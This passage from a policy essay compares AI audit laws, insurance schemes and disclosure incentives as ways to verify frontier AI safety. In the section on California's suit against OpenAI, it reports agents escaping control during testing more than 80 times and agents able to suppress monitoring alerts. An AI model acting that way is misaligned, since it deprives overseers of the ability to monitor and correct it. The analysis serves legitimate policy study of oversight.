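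The requirements after the audit are stricter than California's. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A developer could still redact some details of a damning report, but two public bodies would know that the report existed.

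Fines for breaking the law are low, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the first fine, so a lab that skipped it might pay no more in fines than it saved. Few labs of this size would openly break a safety law to save $1 million, since the bad publicity would hurt them more. The fines would matter more to a lab deciding how much effort to put into the audit.

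Other parts of SB 315 may do more to keep auditors honest. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Employees get an anonymous channel for raising concerns. If a lab reports a serious incident a month after a clean audit, the attorney general has reason to ask what the auditor saw. This makes the lenient auditor in the earlier example more likely to be exposed, even if nobody repeats the audit.

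Labs helped shape these rules. Late amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, according to the Daily Herald. The amendments clarified who may conduct an audit and what it should cover, added ways to protect proprietary information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. These changes don't appear intended to undermine the rules. Clearer qualifications are useful, and auditors will probably need the extra year. But the protocols for proprietary information will largely determine how much of each report the public can read.

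A different Illinois bill would reward labs without requiring any outside check. As introduced in February 2026, SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would also count a developer as complying if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or reached a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Because a lab could gain this protection by publishing its own documents, it would have little legal reason to pay for an audit.

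### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, comes closest to the original plan for regulatory markets. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September.

The bill's duties begin at $50 million in revenue, with a stricter tier starting at $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary. Developers would have to register, publish a framework, undergo annual third-party audits and report incidents quickly. The largest would also face ongoing assessments by licensed IVOs, which would judge whether their frameworks "adequately mitigate catastrophic risks", in the words of BillTrack50.

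Under that test, unlike the one in Illinois, an IVO could fail a lab that followed its framework perfectly if the framework was too weak. Judging a framework is harder than checking compliance, since reasonable experts disagree about what is adequate, and a lab would have more grounds to contest the verdict. But checking only whether a lab kept its own promises reveals little about whether its system is dangerous.

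The bill has the competing verifiers and revocable licences that Fathom wants, along with rules on conflicts of interest. Since the IVOs would compete, developers would presumably choose among them, and if so, the objections to letting clients pick their auditors apply here too. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for disobeying. A lab would fear suspension more than any fine in Illinois, because it could lose the product.

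The bill would pre-empt state laws that impose new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois mandate might never take effect. National rules would spare labs from arranging a slightly different audit for each state, but verification would then depend on how well one federal licensing office did its job.

### The EU Code of Practice

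The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. Signing is voluntary, and the main benefit is that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

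Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator (for instance, with a public call open for 20 business days) and could not find one. The second exception makes sense because few evaluators exist, but a company could also qualify for it by offering unattractive terms.

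The Code is more specific about access than the American laws. After release, signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, and to its written reasoning. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

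The table compares these schemes with two older audit laws.

| Law | Whom it covers, and how often | Who chooses and pays | Independence | Access and reporting | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m; yearly from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in the developer; conflict screening | The statute sets terms of access; redacted report to the state and public | Fines up to $1m, then $3m |
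| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above $50m, yearly; ongoing IVO assessment above $5bn | Probably the developer, since IVOs would compete | Conflict rules for licensed IVOs | Developers publish frameworks and report incidents | IVO can lose its licence; Commerce can restrict dangerous models |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to take part | The developer | No operational or management dependence; fee can't depend on the result | No right of access; IVOs report on themselves | IVO can lose its designation |
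| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law; from 2029 | The company under audit | No conflicting interests, job talks or review of own work | No right of access; report goes to the company | Auditor can lose its registration |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk; exceptions apply | The developer | Independent and qualified | Includes versions with fewest safeguards; reports to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
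| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools; within the year before use | The employer or the tool's vendor | No part in making or using the tool; no financial interest | Public summary of results | Fines of $500 to $1,500 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with 45m or more EU users; yearly | The platform | No related consulting for a year before or after; ten-year limit | All relevant data and premises; report to regulators, edited version to the public | Platform must respond; Commission can fine up to 6 per cent of turnover |

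### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives the best evidence of how a mandate can fail. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit of those tools, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tools' use.

The central calculation is the *impact ratio*. If a tool recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Because the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law, employers whose tools have the lowest ratios have the most reason to ignore Local Law 144.

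A team led by Lucas Wright had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tool meets that description. The team called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

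The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how widespread non-compliance is. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

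Frontier labs would find it harder to escape in this way. Illinois's law applies to developers based on their revenue, which is easier to check than how much a manager relies on a piece of software, and it requires large developers to file disclosure statements with the state. With perhaps half a dozen companies to watch, officials will notice a missing report but may not notice a bad one. New York's experience is more worrying on the second point, because the Comptroller's staff found far more problems than the city did by looking harder at the same evidence.

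### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has much stronger rules. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have a right to see all relevant data, enter premises and have their questions answered. They can't have sold the platform consulting related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. A platform that gets a critical report has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

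Companies complied, and most of the first reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY and KPMG did much of the work, while FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Several large platforms received negative opinions. Under the Commission's rules, one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. These results are evidence against the idea that auditors chosen by their clients will always be lenient, at least when the law gives auditors access and requires the report to go to a regulator.

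Critics object to what the auditors measured. The Act obliges platforms to assess risks to matters such as elections and children's wellbeing, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Nobody had settled what that standard means in practice, so auditors often started from benchmarks that the platforms themselves supplied. An auditor can establish whether a platform has a complaints form much more easily than whether its recommendations harm teenagers, and can avoid the harder question by checking that the platform followed its own procedure for assessing that harm. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones people most wanted to know about.

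Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021 of "audit capture", since a few very large platforms would be the only customers for this kind of audit. There are even fewer frontier labs. The European Commission kept its own investigators alongside the auditors, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million after an inquiry into its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Illinois has given its attorney general the power to impose penalties, but nobody has shown that the office has the experts to judge an AI audit.

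### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on laws that were not written for AI and don't mention auditors, so it is a good test of what liability alone does. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The second is that its testing was a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

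Both claims could increase demand for verification. If a lab can be sued over reassuring statements about safety, it has reason to have an outsider check them before publishing them. The nuisance claim protects people who never bought anything from OpenAI, whom the market for assurance tends to neglect. At least eight states were already suing the company, but over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to users.

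Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If an independent firm had reviewed that environment before the test, a favourable finding would support OpenAI's claim that it took care, and an unfavourable finding that OpenAI ignored would be among the state's strongest evidence.

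OpenAI is already using outside work in its defence. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who listed publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" among the company's responses to the incident. The investigation by METR and Redwood helps OpenAI show that it was open about the break-in, but not that its safeguards were adequate, because the investigators did not assess them.

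Liability can also discourage a lab from looking for problems. The incident count Bonta cites came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK reports. These are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents, or to keep outside evaluators away from the people who do. Mandatory incident reporting, as in Illinois, partly addresses this, because a lab that stays silent then also breaks the law.

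The potential penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it could reach billions if the court counted every person who saw a misleading safety claim. The state has also asked the court to take away any profits from unlawful practices and to order OpenAI to change how it operates. Such an order could include an outside monitor who answers to the judge and whom OpenAI could not dismiss. No court had ruled on any of this by the time of the November reports.

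### Box-ticking and the shortage of auditors

Business groups argue that mandates come too early. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber speaks for companies that would have to pay for audits, but the problem she describes is real. Without a shared understanding of what makes an audit good, companies will buy whatever counts as one, as has happened under Local Law 144 and the vaguer parts of the Digital Services Act.

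Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied at the same hearing that business would not work without audited financial statements, and called the register "a good first step". Financial auditing also began without settled standards, and developed many of them because clients, investors and governments kept asking for audits. Waiting for them in AI could also limit the supply of auditors, since few people will train without some prospect of work.

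The shortage of auditors is less serious for Illinois than it sounds. If six labs each need an annual audit that occupies ten people for six months, the work would take the equivalent of 30 full-time staff, out of the few hundred people who assessed frontier AI for outside bodies in January 2026. The shortage would be much worse if legislators extended the duty to every company that builds on a frontier model, or if each state required its own audit. SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports from similar schemes where practicable, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to monitor whether the market has enough capacity.

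The risk of box-ticking is the stronger part of the objection, but it is a reason to write mandates carefully rather than to reject them. Gujarat's unreliable audits were also compulsory, and they improved under better rules for choosing auditors, paying them and re-checking their work. None of the laws in the table that are now in force stops a company from choosing its own auditor. Illinois could still add re-checks before its first audits in 2028, but its attorney general would need technical staff and access to the same evidence as the auditors.

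## Insurers as verifiers

Like an auditor, an insurer can lose a client by reporting a fault, but it also pays for its own mistakes. Suppose a lab buys a policy that covers up to $50 million of harm to other people. The insurer overlooks a weakness and charges $500,000 a year for a risk that will cost it an average of $2 million a year. It loses an average of $1.5 million a year even if nobody learns that its assessment was careless, whereas the lenient auditor in the earlier example lost money only if somebody exposed its report. Overestimating the risk could also hurt the insurer, because a rival could offer the lab a fairer price.

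### From application to claim

Take a software company that wants cover for an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops (the figures are invented). The insurer's checks run through six steps:

1. The company applies, and states which model the agent runs on, how much money it can pay out and what has gone wrong before.
2. The insurer inspects the agent or pays a specialist to do so. Testers pose as customers and try to get refunds that nobody owes them.
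3. The insurer sets a price. If the tests suggest ten incidents a year at $30,000 each, it expects $300,000 in claims and might charge $450,000 to cover its costs and profit.
4. It attaches conditions. A person must approve large refunds, for instance, and the company bears the first $5,000 of each loss.
5. It monitors the company, which has to report big changes such as a switch to a new model. The insurer may then test the agent again.
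6. When a claim arrives, the insurer investigates and pays, or refuses if the company broke a condition. Either way it learns something for next year's price.

Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else now pays for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' checks outweigh this effect, and finds examples of both success and failure. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30 per cent safer still. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund his research.

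### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. Factory owners mostly treated explosions as acts of God. A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought regular inspection would prevent them. They believed insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections, and would guarantee the quality of those inspections because the inspector's employer would pay if the boiler blew up. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which Munich Re now owns.

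The company reported that its inspectors examined 332 boilers in February 1869 and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Four boilers were beyond repair. Twenty-two had overloaded safety valves, which might not have opened in time. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and made a hole in it. The company's inspectors found many such defects in places where the law already required a yearly inspection, because official inspectors only tested whether a boiler held water under pressure and did not look for corrosion inside.

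HSB refused to cover a boiler until its owner had put it in good repair. Of the 2,500 boilers it insured, one suffered slight damage in one month. These are the company's own figures, and they include no comparison with uninsured boilers, whose owners may have been less careful anyway.

In 1866, a year after a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery, 22 companies in Germany's Baden region founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to TÜV SÜD (2016), its successor. Hamburg's boiler operators set up another in 1869. TÜV NORD says both followed the Manchester Steam Users Association in England. The German associations grew into the TÜV bodies, which now inspect many other kinds of equipment. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* credits the Baden association's success with ending state inspections.

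Several features of boilers made this work. Explosions were frequent, so an insurer covering a few thousand boilers soon learned which ones failed. Causes such as low water, excess pressure and rust were familiar, and an inspector could find them with a hammer and a lamp. Repairs were well understood, and a boiler hardly changed between visits. One explosion did not set off others across the country, and the damage was usually small enough for a policy to cover.

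The refund agent has most of these features, since its mistakes are frequent, inexpensive and easy to count, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen has none of them.

### Compulsory insurance instead of licensed verifiers

In a proposal republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil suggests replacing IVOs, the licensed private verifiers in several American bills, with a requirement that frontier developers carry liability insurance. The insurer would do the IVO's job. It could hire the same specialists or pay an independent evaluator, which would then answer to a company with money at risk.

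The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, as it already does for car insurance, instead of policing verifiers' technical judgements. Unlike some versions of the IVO plan, the insurance policy would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

Supporters of IVOs admire Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies product safety. Weil points out that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. American car insurers likewise fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

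A policy would cover the whole developer for a year at a time. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already tested would trigger a new assessment. Insurers charge more when they can't judge a risk, so a developer could lower its premium by giving evaluators the access they now have to negotiate for.

Insurance depends on liability, however. If nobody can successfully sue a lab, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, addressed to advisers in California whose draft had suggested that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

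Weil concedes that when a catastrophe would cost far more than an insurer could pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the gravest risks. These measures are sensible, but they remove part of the advantage he claims over licensing, because government officials or courts would need technical knowledge to decide whether an assessment was false.

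### The AI Underwriting Company

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of AVERI's funders, is the best-known attempt to combine AI insurance with outside testing. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025).

Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls, grouped under safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address risks that older security certificates leave out, such as *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Third-party auditors check whether a company meets the standard. The article compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, the security report for software suppliers, and says that how much weight the certificate carries will depend partly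 on how AIUC governs it.

In February 2026 AIUC insured agents made by ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* says the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by a model), and that traditional insurers, which it doesn't name, back the policy. The policy can be called the first only in a narrow sense, because a table of products in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) dates AI liability cover from another firm, Armilla, to April 2025.

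| Seller | Cover | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents, $50m, tied to an AIUC-1 audit | Traditional insurers |
| Armilla | AI liability, raised to $25m in January 2026 | Insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies, from January 2026 | Backing from the Lloyd's of London market |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses, from March 2026 | Munich Re |

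HSB's boiler inspectors worked for the company that paid the claims. AIUC divides those roles. It writes the standard, outside auditors apply it, and other insurers back the policy. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the standard and the insurance as two businesses in one company. A lenient standard would attract more customers to both, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of the loss it bears. If the other insurers bear all of it, they have the same incentive HSB had, and AIUC's is closer to a certifier's. AIUC would still have some reason to be strict, because it would have no insurance to sell if those insurers withdrew.

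The public learns little about frontier models from these products, which mostly cover businesses that sell or use AI against ordinary commercial losses. Someone reading an AIUC-1 certificate for a voice agent learns nothing about whether the lab that built the underlying model could stop someone from stealing its weights.

### Exclusions

Many insurers already cover AI without having decided to, because older policies that don't mention AI may still pay for harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" claims that surprised them in the 2010s. By 2025 some insurers were excluding AI from such policies, and interest in doing so grew in 2026.

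The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Its product liability form, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a chatbot gave a factory the wrong furnace temperature and the furnace caught fire, an insurer whose policy contained this exclusion could refuse to pay.

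W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it applies even when a client fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

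Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions that have been filed. In July, someone who helped write the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and a lawyer in the same article expected some to charge extra for AI instead. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, says the broadest of the three exclusions is beginning to appear on policies.

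An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it and receives no claims to learn from. But exclusions may create customers for insurers that do inspect. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost, which would benefit Munich Re, the parent company of HSB. A company that asks for separate cover will probably have to answer questions about its AI. As the law firm Fenwick points out, cyber insurance developed this way.

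### What the policy limit does to the incentive

Every policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. As an illustration, suppose a lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and its policy has a $100 million limit. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, while the expected harm to society is $100 million a year.

If an audit halved the chance, society's expected loss would fall by $50 million a year, but the insurer's would fall by only $500,000. The insurer would pay for an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, if the price were near the bottom of the estimated range of $300,000 to $600,000. It would not pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, though society would gain 50 times that amount.

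| Policy limit | Insurer's yearly saving from the audit | Share of society's $50m saving |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0.5m | 1% |
| $500m | $2.5m | 5% |
| $2bn | $10m | 20% |
| $10bn | $50m | 100% |

This gap disappears when losses are small and frequent. If the refund agent causes $300,000 of harm a year and the policy covers nearly all of it, an audit that halves the harm saves the insurer almost as much as it saves society. Boiler insurers were in roughly this position.

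The example leaves out the lab's own potential loss. If the lab could pay $4 billion beyond its insurance and expected a court to make it do so, the audit would save it another $20 million a year, so it ought to buy the audit itself. It won't if it doubts that anyone would trace the harm to it, or if its managers think the chance of the harm is far below 1 per cent. The remaining $5.9 billion falls on the victims in any case, and nobody with a say in the audit has a financial reason to prevent that loss.

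The example may also understate what the insurer would pay for an audit. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover. At that rate, a $100 million policy would bring in at least $6 million, while the expected loss in the example is $1 million a year. Most of the price would be for uncertainty, so an insurer whose audit showed that the risk was 1 per cent could undercut its rivals and still profit. That might justify spending $1 million on an audit, but not $20 million.

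### Missing data and shared failures

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has produced few. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to face the same problems as cyber insurers. Companies hid most cyberattacks because no law required them to report the attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

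Insurers have often priced dangers before they had much data. Trout's best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they were allowing for serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer. This is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so their prices always imply a higher risk than they believe there is. But a verifier that errs towards caution when it knows little is still useful.

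Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Trout finds that life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers had not imagined long lockdowns and lost heavily. Labs and outside researchers have at least named the main catastrophic risks from AI. Laws that make labs report incidents, as in Illinois, would also give insurers some of the data that cyber insurers lacked.

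Insurers also rely on their clients' accidents being unrelated. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in any year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 clients use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board, lists dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour among the risks of AI.

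When many clients rely on the same AI model, insurers normally set low limits and add exclusions, which reduce their reason to check the model. But an insurer that covers all those clients also has an unusually strong interest in the model's safety, and it doesn't work for the lab. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument about fire. A householder who fireproofs a home gets none of the benefit to the neighbours, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. The AI insurer could tell its clients that they will pay more unless the lab lets somebody examine the model. It couldn't force the lab to agree, but 1,000 customers would raise the issue with the lab.

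### Insurers that check less

Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurers send clients a long questionnaire instead of inspecting their computers. The questionnaire often misses how a client has set up its safeguards. Brokers and clients press for light checks, and an insurer that insists on more can lose business. Insurers therefore face much the same pressure as auditors paid by the companies they audit. As a result, insurers base premiums mainly on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing.

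An insurer can also save money without preventing harm, because it pays for successful claims, not accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes kept details of failed safeguards out of the record in case they came up in court. A lab's insurer might similarly advise the lab not to write down what its monitors caught.

Trout answers that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable, even in 2017, when two large attacks struck companies around the world. He accepts that this is little evidence of whether insurers price each client accurately. That is a serious concession for verification, because an insurer can be right about 1,000 clients on average without knowing which of them are dangerous, and the average doesn't show the public whether one lab's claims are true.

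To prevent light checking, he proposes a single specialist insurer, which couldn't lose clients to a laxer rival. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for weaker ones. Its ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports, which suggests it can tell stronger plants from weaker ones. Clear and strict liability would also help, because lawyers could do less to reduce claims and insurers would gain more from preventing accidents.

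### Labs that insure themselves

The largest AI companies may not need an outside insurer. Many corporations own a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects that Google and Microsoft would use one if the law allowed it, and that the captive would do little to correct its parent's judgement. As a verifier, it would be no more independent than an internal team. A rich company that insures itself bears its own losses, but this doesn't help outsiders find out whether its safety claims are true.

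Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes such as chemical or biological attacks. The limit would be $2 billion or more, and developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. In the example, a $2 billion limit would make an audit worth $10 million a year to the insurer, enough to pay for any of the four assurance levels at their estimated prices. He thinks a broad mandate with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, since insurers would exclude the catastrophes or wait to learn about the other risks from claims.

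Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of such cover. The labs could instead form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or the government could force insurers into a pool. He prefers the mutual, and says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve one. The labs would own this verifier, though, and labs that review one another have reasons to be lenient. But each lab would also pay for the others' accidents, which should make them stricter about dangers they expect to pay for, though not about a disaster with losses far above the coverage limit.

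Nuclear power offers a model for losses above the limit. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry cover, made clear who was liable, and promised government help with larger losses. A later provision requires every reactor operator to help pay for an accident at any reactor. Weil would apply the same rule to frontier labs, which would give each lab a stake in how careful its rivals are. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens.

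Private cover can also grow slowly, as it has in the nuclear industry, where the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay has barely risen since 1957, adjusted for inflation. No private fund could cover the worst cases in AI, and free government cover would weaken everyone's reason to be careful. Trout suggests that the government charge for its guarantee according to the risk. In the example, the audit would save a government that promised to pay the $8 billion above a $2 billion policy $40 million a year, so the government would have good reason to require an audit before giving the guarantee.

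## Whether independent verifiers can pay their way

Until insurers or governments require audits, verifiers depend on customers who choose to pay for their work. Economic theory suggests that some labs should be among these customers, because a lab with good safeguards gains from proving that it has them.

### Why a good lab might pay for verification

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose buyers can't judge quality for themselves, but a seller can prove it. The best seller will do so, because otherwise buyers will pay it only an average price. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers are worse than average and offer them less, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to prove its quality too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers can infer that a seller who offers none is the worst.

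In a hypothetical market with three labs, buyers who knew the quality of each model would pay 90, 60 and 30 for them. Buyers who can't tell the models apart pay the average, 60, for each. If verification is free, the best lab gets verified and earns 90. Buyers would then pay only 45, the average value of the other two models, for an unverified one, so the middle lab gains 15 by getting verified as well. The weakest lab ends up with 30.

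Now suppose verification costs 20. The best lab gains 30 from it, for a net gain of 10. The middle lab would gain only 15, so it stays silent. Buyers can't tell the two silent labs apart, so they pay 45 for either one's model, which is 15 more than the weakest lab's model is worth.

If the cost fell below 15, the middle lab would get verified too. A change in buyers' expectations could have the same effect even at the original cost of 20. If buyers assume that every decent lab gets verified, they will also assume that an unverified lab is the worst one and pay it 30. The middle lab then gains 30 from verification instead of 15, so it gets verified, which confirms the buyers' assumption. A widely known promise, such as the White House accord's commitment to outside auditors, could therefore increase demand for verification even though nobody can enforce it. But buyers would have to notice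 which labs had kept the promise and be able to tell a good audit from a poor one.

People don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal a number or withhold it, and another had to guess it. Players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and the guessers overestimated the numbers they couldn't see. The theory also covers only quality that buyers care about, so the disclosure it predicts does little for people who never buy from the AI lab.

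Frontier labs don't behave as the simple version of the theory predicts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but concludes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". If silence hurt labs and audits were cheap, all but the weakest lab would have had an independent audit by then.

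Labs have accepted some outside testing that no law required. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that before GPT-5's release, OpenAI gave outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access. The evaluators included the American and British government institutes and Microsoft's red team, although Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. A few weeks of work before each release won't support a permanent team.

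### Who might ask for more than a certificate

Large businesses are the most obvious source of demand for outside verification. Many already ask software suppliers for security reports, and some ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. To be certified, a company has to show an outside firm that it has a system for assessing AI risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified by one such firm, Schellman. So a lab will pay an outsider voluntarily when customers value the result. But the standard covers how a company manages AI, and a lab with good procedures could still release a model with weak filters.

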